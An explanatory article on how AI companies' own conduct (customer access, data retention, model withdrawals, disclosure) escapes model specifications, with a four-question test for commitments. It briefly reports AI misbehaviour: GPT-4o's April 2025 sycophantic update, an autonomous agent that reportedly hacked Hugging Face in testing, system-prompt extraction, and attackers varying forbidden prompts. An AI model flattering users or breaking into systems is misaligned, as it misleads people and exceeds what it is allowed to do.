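# Public commitments on how AI companies behave, beyond how their models behave

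## Company decisions that model rules leave open, and how to test a commitment

AI developers are the companies that train AI models and decide how to release, change and sell them. Several publish a model specification, a document that states how they want their models to behave, including which requests to refuse, whose instructions to follow when two people want different things, and how candid to be. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution.

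AI companies, rather than their models, make many of the decisions that matter to users and the public, such as whether to keep people's conversations or how much warning to give before withdrawing a model they rely on. A company commitment is a public statement of what the developer itself will or will not do. Developers make many of these commitments in usage policies, help pages, blog posts and pledges to governments. They are usually harder to find than the model rules, and harder to hold anyone to. Since 2023, governments, researchers and some developers have proposed ways to make company conduct as public and as easy to check as model conduct. In 2025, California wrote part of that idea into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

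### What a model specification binds

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule a level of authority. At the top are root rules, which no instruction can override. Below them come rules that OpenAI can vary by product or type of user, then instructions from businesses that build on the models, then instructions from the end user, and finally guidelines, which context can override even without an instruction. (OpenAI calls the businesses "developers"; here that word always means the company that trains the model.) When instructions conflict, the one with more authority prevails. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates this with a user who wants help making a bomb, where the safety rule prevails, and a user who asks the model to roast him, where the request generally prevails over a low-ranking default against abuse.

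OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rules now come under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In a typical example, a person who once mentioned wanting predictable hours asks the model to compare job offers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may use that earlier preference as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

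Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on explanation than on ranks, though it has some firm rules. For instance, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This is about as close as a model rule comes to restraining the company behind it. But Anthropic trains the model and edits the constitution. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, not some that it trains for specialised uses.

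OpenAI's Spec tries to describe how its models will behave zero to three months from now, and OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee. The company lists several reasons a model may fall short, including training that lags behind the text and training that generalizes poorly to new situations. With the latest update, it said again that current models do not yet fully reflect the document (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). If ChatGPT breaks a rule in the Spec, that is a defect, perhaps a serious one, but OpenAI has not necessarily broken a promise.

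In the 2025 text, OpenAI asserted only that the public version may omit details but is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* pointed out that this type of assurance is of little use without a commitment to keep it true. Even if a company says its published spec is the full one, it could start keeping the real spec secret the next year without breaking any commitment.

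### Decisions that stay with the company

OpenAI says the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product." The Spec doesn't cover usage policies, monitoring, enforcement or features such as memory. Seven kinds of company decision fall mostly outside it.

| Decision | What model rules mostly leave open |
|---|---|
| Customers and access | Which people, firms and governments may use a model, on what terms, and when the developer cuts them off |
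| User data | How long the developer keeps conversations, whether it trains on them, and with whom it shares them |
| Model changes and withdrawals | When the developer alters or retires a model, and how much notice it gives |
| Internal use of unreleased models | What work the developer gives to models the public cannot see, and under which rules |
| Incident disclosure | Which failures the developer reports, to whom and how soon |
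| Pausing | Which findings would make the developer stop training or hold back a release |
| Corporate governance | Who inside the company can approve, overrule or rewrite all of the above |

Protecting user data depends on both model rules and company decisions. The October 2026 Spec has a new section on considering context carefully, under which, according to Infobae, the model should use memory and personalisation in proportion and with respect for privacy. That section governs how the model uses information it already has. However well the model behaves, the company still decides how long to store conversations.

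Withdrawals are a clearer case. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 29 January 2026 the company announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with 15 days' notice. In May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, an older reasoning model. There may be good reasons for the differences, but a subscriber could not have worked out any of the three figures from rules about how a model should answer questions.

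The commenter on LessWrong also raised internal use. Suppose a company offers one chatbot to the public and uses a more powerful version in-house to automate its research, security and lobbying. The commenter argued that an admirable public spec offers little reassurance if the internal model's spec requires it to act in the company's interest. The case is hypothetical, but outsiders can at least probe a public model to see whether it follows its spec, and they can't do that with an internal one.

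CNA reported that the October update came amid growing scrutiny of OpenAI, after the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. A model rule can forbid such a break-in, but unless a law applies, the company decides whether and how quickly to tell the victim, the state or the public.

On pausing, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate document on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. On governance, it says that anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. It does not name the approvers or explain who could overrule them.

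The division is not entirely clean, because OpenAI also uses the Model Spec to make promises in its own name. In the red-line principles of the October 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or exclusion at scale, or for eroding participation in civic processes, which is a promise about customers. A further set of promises applies to OpenAI's own consumer products, especially ChatGPT. In it, the company promises to be more transparent whenever it significantly adapts model behaviour, for example to satisfy local law. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow this second set but does not require it.

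Two more promises concern what OpenAI does out of users' sight. It says it will never use system messages, which are instructions it inserts into a conversation, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in consumer products. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. These promises are specific as such promises go, and they cover company decisions that a list of model rules would miss. But they are very hard to check, because users may be unaware of system messages, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec's definitions, and they cannot inspect a company's intentions in training.

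Anthropic's constitution includes promises about the company's own conduct, such as one to preserve the weights (the trained parameters) of models it has deployed, except in extreme cases. This promise applies to withdrawn models, but it does not guarantee anyone continued access to them.

Outsiders can follow revisions to model specifications, which is an advantage over most company policies. Few people could compare successive versions of a data-retention policy, for example. OpenAI placed its Model Spec in the public domain, as it explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so anyone may keep and republish old copies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) used a comparison of the October 2026 version with its predecessor and judged the two philosophically and practically similar.

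### Who proposed extending publication to company conduct

The first large attempt came from the White House. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the contents. There are eight commitments, under the headings of safety, security and trust:

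- testing models for dangerous capabilities and flaws, inside the company and with outsiders;
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- rewarding third parties who report vulnerabilities;
- marking AI-generated audio and images;
- reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests;
- researching societal risks;
- applying AI to major social problems.

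The administration presented these commitments as a first step that the companies would take immediately, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

Nearly all of this is company conduct, so it went beyond model rules, but only selectively. Nothing in the eight headings obliges a company to give notice before withdrawing a model, to pause, or to explain who makes its decisions. Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories and found very uneven results, faulted the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. They asked that future commitments be precise about the goal and what evidence would count as meeting it, fit the particular company's business, and be verifiable by the public. To make that possible, they suggested a report from each company six months after signing.

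In *TIME* in October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, wrote that they were concerned that the public had no reliable way of knowing what the leading laboratories were building. They proposed four measures: disclosure when a developer reaches a major new capability, publication of the goals and specification to which it trains its models, publication of its case that the models are safe, and protection for whistleblowers. The second would require developers to publish a model specification, which had been voluntary. The first and last would also cover matters inside the company, including unreleased models and employees who know that a public account is false.

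*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the text that most influenced what followed. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to report on how the state should approach generative AI. The report, published in June 2025, offers eight principles, which it bases on an ethos of "trust but verify". It takes no position on any particular bill.

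For Bommasani and colleagues, the trusting half of the phrase means that companies hold much of the expertise, so policy should draw on it and ask them to publish information about their systems, to standards that policymakers set. The verifying half adds ways to check whether the published account is true. These include independent evaluation by third parties, legal protection for those evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. They give as their reason that the industry has not settled on norms of transparency by itself. They found "systemic opacity in key areas", and say outsiders know too little about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment, and downstream effects.

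Disclosure may seem a weak response if the dangers are as serious as some of the report's own reviewers believe. The report defends it partly on grounds of timing, arguing that the science of testing AI systems is immature and that policies that generate evidence allow better policies later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) restates this as a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53 as an attempt to escape the dilemma, and credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it depends on somebody acting on the evidence, which publication alone does not ensure.

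In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework for federal or state law. It would require the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a system card (a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) for each new model. They would be legally liable for lying about their compliance. Anthropic said that agreeing on safety standards would take time, and that disclosure could serve in the interim without burdening small companies. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in how such rules are written, and the framework asked for much that it already did. Even so, the framework includes legal liability for false statements, which a purely voluntary pledge lacks.

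These proposals come from a small circle of people. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report and a co-author of the study of the White House commitments. Ball, who advised on the 2026 Carnegie report, has since joined OpenAI, and Cuéllar, who helped write it, has since joined Anthropic. These connections may help explain why the proposals are so similar. They concentrate on severe risks and the related tests, safeguards and incidents. They cover user data, the choice of customers and the withdrawal of models far less, although these are the company decisions that most users are likely to encounter.

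### Four questions for any commitment

The tools that came out of these proposals can be compared by their coverage and enforceability. Coverage is the range of company decisions that a policy, scorecard or law addresses, measured here against the seven rows of the table above. Enforceability is whether someone outside the company can detect a breach and impose consequences for it. The two vary separately, so a pledge may address all seven rows and still bind nobody.

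For single commitments, the test used throughout is this reference's own, though its first two questions owe something to the recommendations of Wang and colleagues:

1. Does the commitment name an act, a responsible party and a deadline?
2. Can an outsider observe a breach?
3. Does the company announce a change to the commitment?
4. Does a breach have a consequence?

The third question is there because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. A commitment that the company may edit without telling anyone offers little protection even if it passes the other three.

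One sentence in the seventh White House commitment begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and goes on to list advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working proactively to manage AI's risks. It does poorly on the first question because "empowering" and "advancing" have no point of completion, the responsible party is the signatories in general, and there is no date. To score it, Wang and colleagues had to break it into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company takes steps to protect children, and look for public documents that showed a yes.

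The commitment does no better on the second question, because a score of zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it did a great deal and published none of it. The signatories had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. The White House arrangement also had no procedure for a company to report that it had changed or dropped its approach, and no penalty for a breach. It is hard to imagine conduct, short of abolishing the safety team, that would clearly violate the sentence.

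OpenAI announced in its release notes of 28 May 2026 that "OpenAI o3 will be retired from ChatGPT on August 26, 2026", after a 90-day sunset period, which matches the dates. The act and the deadline are exact. The sentence doesn't name who will retire the model, but the notice is on OpenAI's own help site and concerns its own product, so the responsible party is clear. The scope is also clear, since the notice applies only to ChatGPT and leaves access through the API, the interface for software built on the models, unchanged.

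Any paying subscriber could detect a breach by opening the model settings before the date and finding o3 gone. The result on the third question is mixed. The release notes are dated and public, so they are an obvious place for OpenAI to announce a new date, but the notice doesn't commit OpenAI to doing so. Even this sentence fails on the fourth question. A subscriber who lost o3 a month early could prove it with a screenshot, complain and cancel the subscription, but the notice offers no refund, no extension and nobody outside OpenAI to appeal to.

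## Publishing customer and data policies

Every large developer already publishes policies on customers and user data, the first two rows of the table above. A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a model. A privacy policy, usually accompanied by help pages, describes what the company does with the text they enter. Both kinds of policy are older than model specifications; OpenAI's log of changes to its usage policy begins in February 2021. A usage policy is an unusual company commitment, though, because it binds the customer much more than the company.

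### What a customer policy contains

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits a prompt, whether through the Claude app, the API or another firm's product built on Claude. Its universal standards forbid uses such as developing weapons, breaking into computer systems without permission, and tracking people without their consent. Other uses come with conditions. For example, an employer that uses Claude to screen job applicants must have a qualified person review each recommendation, with authority to change it, and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Further guidelines cover consumer chatbots, products for minors, and agents that act on a user's behalf.

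OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) cover many of the same topics. All three companies want a human involved before a model makes a consequential decision about someone's job, housing or insurance. Some of their differences may surprise customers. OpenAI bars political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic and Google bar deception in politics, so a candidate writing an honest leaflet can apparently get help from Claude but not ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google prohibit sexually explicit content in general, while OpenAI prohibits it where it is violent, non-consensual or involves minors. Google's policy is by far the shortest and does not mention weapons or the military.

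Developers also restrict some capabilities to customers they have vetted. Claude has real-time safeguards that block certain requests in fields such as cybersecurity, including some that legitimate researchers might make. Security researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists to its Life Sciences Verification Program, for access with adjusted safeguards. Each program has its own eligibility criteria, which the usage policy does not list. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, after considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do and what safeguards it has. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models.

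Anthropic also restricts access by geography, under a separate Supported Regions Policy. But the company does not always control where it can sell. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, within days of their release. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that Anthropic withdrew both models because it had no immediate way to verify users' identities. US customers therefore lost access too, and they could not have predicted this from the list of supported regions.

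The grounds for losing access are broad. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a more gradual process, in which Google notifies a user once it has confirmed a violation and may restrict the account after repeated ones. OpenAI and Google both offer an appeal. There is a case for broad grounds, since a company that had to prove misuse before acting would often act too late, but customers can't predict from the text which conduct will lead to a warning and which to a ban.

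### Exceptions and enforcement choices

All three companies reserve the right to make exceptions to their own rules. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with governments to fit the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. None of the three policies lists a customer that has received an exception.

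Undisclosed exceptions make a usage policy harder to enforce than vague wording does. Suppose a journalist learns that a government agency is using Claude to track people's movements without their consent. The usage policy forbids that, but the agency might have a contract that allows it. The journalist cannot tell whether Anthropic failed to enforce the rule or agreed to waive it, and so cannot say that anyone has broken a commitment.

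OpenAI reduces the problem somewhat by publishing limits on its exceptions. National security customers must comply with its requirements on human judgment over the use of force, and with the prohibitions in its national security principles on mass domestic surveillance and evading legal oversight. These limits may be the most useful part of the policy for outsiders because, on paper, they apply regardless of what an individual contract allows. Checking compliance would still require someone to see how the customer uses the model.

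On enforcement, these documents mostly describe procedure. Google describes using automated detection and human review. Anthropic names the team responsible and commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. None of the policies gives the number of accounts banned, misuse reports received or government requests for user data answered. Companies that release such totals do so in separate publications. These totals would help, particularly if they included the number of successful appeals, but a count of banned accounts would not show which customers the company had reviewed and decided to keep.

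### Following a chat and an API call

Data policies are more exact, because they contain periods of time. They also differ sharply between consumers and businesses.

Suppose someone with a personal account asks a chatbot about a new prescription. The table shows what happens to the conversation at three companies. The entries for Claude come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and those for ChatGPT from OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* and *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The entries for Gemini, Google's chatbot, come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which recorded Google's policies in May 2025. Google may have changed them since.

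| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the chat | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Yes, by default |
| Ordinary storage | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Until the user deletes the chat | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 or 36 |
| Longer or separate periods | 2 years for chats flagged as violations, 7 for their safety scores; 5 for feedback | Longer where law or security requires it | 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
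| Private mode | No training on incognito chats | No training on temporary chats; a copy for up to 30 days | No training on temporary chats; storage for 3 days |

If a user deletes a conversation, both Anthropic and OpenAI remove it from view immediately and from their systems within 30 days, subject to exceptions, including a legal one. For example, a court order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI affected the company's retention of user data, and OpenAI published *Response to NYT data demands* to explain the situation to customers.

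Deletion also can't undo training. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but the data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. Likewise, a user who changes the setting a year late only keeps their chats out of future training runs.

Anthropic's documents are less clear than the table suggests about how long it keeps the chats of people who refuse training. When the company changed its terms in 2025, it told these people that its existing 30-day retention period would continue. The current help page mentions 30 days only for chats that the user deletes. According to the page, Anthropic otherwise keeps personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary". The two statements may be compatible, but readers can't tell from the page how long Anthropic keeps a chat that nobody deletes.

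Suppose a pharmacy chain sends the same question through the API, from its own app. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary, and some API features store further data to work. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except where it has legal duties, needs the data to enforce its usage policy, or offers a service or has an agreement with other terms. Anthropic keeps flagged material for the same two and seven years as in consumer accounts.

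Some businesses negotiate zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as an arrangement in which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses at rest after handling the request. The customer needs Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse.

In June 2026 Anthropic cut back this arrangement for its most capable models. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), it keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, including for customers who have zero retention elsewhere. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and the company can't detect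 the pattern if it deletes each request immediately. By default no employee can read the stored text, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

This is a serious safety argument, and customers who object can stay with other models on their old terms. But even the strongest privacy promise Anthropic sells does not automatically cover its future models.

### What the Stanford study found

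King and colleagues at Stanford University made the most systematic comparison of these documents. They chose six US developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each developer's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links, then opened an account with each chatbot to collect any further policies shown during sign-up, in the interface and in the settings. This produced 28 documents. The researchers coded them by hand for practices such as training, retention and sharing, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

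The researchers' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies did not address the question. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the chat interface, which mentioned using interactions to improve services "including AI models", and their own summary table marks Amazon's default as unspecified. They also contradict themselves about Google, which has an opt-out in the table but no clear way to opt out in the text. The researchers had to piece together each company's practice from scattered pages, so these slips are understandable, and they show how hard it would be for an ordinary user to do the same.

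King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, and that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. The companies generally did not train on business customers' chats unless those customers opted in, which the researchers call a two-tiered system. Nearly every company had secondary policies describing practices that its main privacy policy did not mention, and the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

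The study covers only what companies wrote, not what they did. A company might delete data promptly despite having a vague policy, or fail to follow a precise one. But the study does measure what a member of the public can find out, which is the first thing a published policy should provide.

The most important change since May 2025, Anthropic's new training default, came early enough for the researchers to take it into account. Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy again, effective 8 July 2026. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) lists biometric identity checks and broader rules on sharing data with third parties when Claude acts as an agent. Techzine reported that, depending on the verification method, Anthropic can store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video of the user, and a template of the user's face. OpenAI's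 basic position appears unchanged, as ChatGPT still keeps a chat until the user deletes it.

### How Anthropic changed its training default

Until September 2025 Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had explicitly opted in. It was the only one of the six companies to require this. In August it announced new terms for its free and paid personal plans in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up with the training setting and had until 8 October to accept the terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training.

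Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but they already had one, and the change was to what happens if they don't make it. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks revisions to online terms, and described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues describe it the same way and stress that most people leave default settings alone, especially when they cannot see the consequences.

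Anthropic handled the revision openly by industry standards. It gave more than a month's notice, pushed the effective date back from 28 September to 8 October, and applied the new terms only to new or resumed conversations. On the four questions, Anthropic specified an act and a date and announced the change to the people it affected, but their only remedies were to switch the setting off or leave. Anthropic had never promised to keep the old default, so the change did not break a promise.

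Business customers were exempt. The new terms did not apply to Claude for Work, to government and education customers, or to the API.

### What California requires developers to post about training data

Company policies do not say where training data comes from, a gap partly filled by AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court describing the core duty as a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve listed topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. A user could therefore learn that a model's training data included personal information, but not whether it included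 their own.

There is little evidence yet about how well companies have complied. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies already working to comply, but this doesn't show how much their summaries reveal. King and colleagues, writing before the law took effect, expected it to have limited impact because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

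Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took nearly the opposite view. It sued California's attorney general in late December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that datasets are valuable because competitors do not know what is in them, so forced publication destroys property. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the company brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, so it also objects to the state compelling it to speak.

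In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to halt the law while the case continued. He held that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautions against reading this ruling on emergency relief as approval of the law itself. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July the Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief supporting disclosure. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large developers control nearly all information about how they build their systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of the year.

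The more general the summaries AB 2013 accepts, the weaker the complaint that the law gives away trade secrets, but the stronger the complaint that readers learn little from them. The European Union faces a similar problem because it also requires a public summary of training data.

### The power to rewrite, and its limits

A developer can usually change its usage and data policies on its own. Anthropic says it will update its usage policy as technology and risks evolve, and OpenAI says it updates its rules as it learns. Both give customers notice, which lets them prepare for a change but gives them no say in it. OpenAI's change log dates its latest revision to 21 October 2026, 30 days before the revision took effect. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that archives company terms, shows that Anthropic's current policy was online at least three weeks before its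 effective date of 12 November.

Help pages are the weakest point because they contain so much of the detail. King and colleagues observed that most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to secondary policies. A retention period on a help page can therefore pass the first of the four questions, because it specifies an exact act and deadline, but fail the third.

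A good reason to let companies revise these rules is that models and misuse change. Anthropic could hardly have written its retention terms for Mythos-class models before it knew what those models could do, and a ban on new forms of fraud is no use if it takes a year to adopt. But companies can also use that power for commercial advantage. The 2025 training default was partly for safety and partly commercial by Anthropic's own account, since it wanted both better detection of misuse and more capable models.

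Contracts restrain the company to some extent, and most for customers with bargaining power. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) confirms that existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions in them. A large business can negotiate a written data retention period. Consumers also have a contract, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), but OpenAI drafted it, and it includes arbitration provisions for disputes.

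Privacy law gives consumers some protection that a company can't remove by changing its own policy. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to all six developers in the Stanford study when they serve Californians. It gives residents the right to know what data a company has collected about them, to correct or delete it, to limit the use of sensitive information, and to opt out of the sale of their data. It also forbids companies from treating people worse for using these rights. Companies must publish the categories of data they collect, where they get the data, why they collect it, and to whom they disclose it. The law does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data or require them to ask permission before training on a chat.

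The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require businesses to disclose their data practices and to follow them as stated. A false privacy policy is therefore riskier for a company than a vague one, which may explain some of the vagueness in these policies. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC has ordered to delete both the personal data they used to train AI systems and the algorithms they built with it. When they wrote in 2025, the FTC had taken no such action against a large developer of language models.

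## Keeping change logs for models and company policies

A change log is a dated public record of what a company changed in a model or policy, and why. Companies change their policies occasionally and their models more often, usually under the same product name. A change log mainly helps answer the third of the four questions, whether the company announces a change. It also helps with the second, because outsiders will struggle to show that a change broke a promise if they don't know when it happened.

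### What a useful entry records

A user who picks the same model from a menu on two different days may not get the same system. The company may have trained the model further, which changes its weights. It may have edited the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, or loosened a safeguard such as a filter on dangerous requests. It may have changed the routing, meaning which servers or which version of the model handle a request. A useful change log entry identifies which of these changed.

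The entry below is invented, including the model and every figure.

| Field | Invented entry | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Larch 4 in the consumer app; "larch-4-latest" in the API | Tell whether the change affects them |
| Date | Staged release, 12 to 14 May 2026 | Compare it with the date a problem began |
| What changed | Weights: further training on medical conversations. System prompt: one line on warnings removed. Safeguards and routing: no change | Look for a cause in the right place |
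| Reason | Users complained of repeated warnings in answers about common medicines | Judge whether the change worked |
| Tests rerun | Medical accuracy: 91%, previously 90%. Flattery and dangerous requests: no measurable change. Not rerun: languages other than English | See what the company did not check |
| Users affected | All app users; API customers on the "latest" name, about 40% of API traffic | Estimate the scale |
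| Staying on the old version | API customers can call "larch-4-2026-03-02" until 1 November. App users cannot go back | Test the new version before moving |

A company would probably be most tempted to omit from its change log the list of tests it did not rerun. But if Spanish-speaking users started getting bad medical answers on 13 May, that list would be the first useful clue.

### What developers publish now

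Developers already publish many of these facts, but rarely in one place. Release notes are often exact about retirements, as with OpenAI's notice for o3, but vaguer about changes in behaviour. API customers have better protection, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to model versions with a date in the name. A business can keep using one version while it tests the next, until the company retires the older one. People who use the chat apps generally get whichever version the company is running.

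Some companies also publish system prompts. Anthropic began posting dated prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI published Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the prompt. Readers can compare two versions of a prompt line by line, but they can't learn about weights, filters or routing from them.

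Post-mortems, in which a company explains a failure, are the most informative documents. They are also the least regular, because a company usually writes one only when enough people have complained.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

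OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. According to VentureBeat (2025), the company published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, five days after the release began. The software developer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second statement, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good post-mortem after an outage.

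That second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to training, where reward signals score the model's answers and push it towards the higher-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

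OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the release process included no specific test for it. OpenAI released the model based on the trial results.

In a log entry on 24 April, OpenAI could have told users that the model had changed and that their ratings now helped to shape it. Anyone who got strange answers that weekend could then have linked them to the change. OpenAI would not have warned users about the flattery, since it had not measured flattery.

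It would also have helped outsiders look for the cause of the flattery in the right place. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and searched them for changes that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI said the cause was probably in the training, and that Sunday's prompt edit was a remedy. Someone who had only the two prompts could easily conclude that the old prompt had caused the flattery.

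OpenAI worded its promise to communicate better in two ways. In one passage it commits to proactively telling users about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explaining known limitations. Near the end it says only that it will "try to communicate even subtle changes" that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. The weaker version lets OpenAI judge which changes are meaningful, and it had misjudged that in April.

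### Anthropic's post-mortems

Anthropic had a different problem a few months later, when Claude's answers got worse without any change to its weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, one of them sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

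The other two bugs affected how the software picked each piece of text. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could discard the most probable next word.

On 12 September, Anthropic reported in a public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and mitigated the causes, and promised a technical post-mortem the following week. It published the post-mortem on schedule on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

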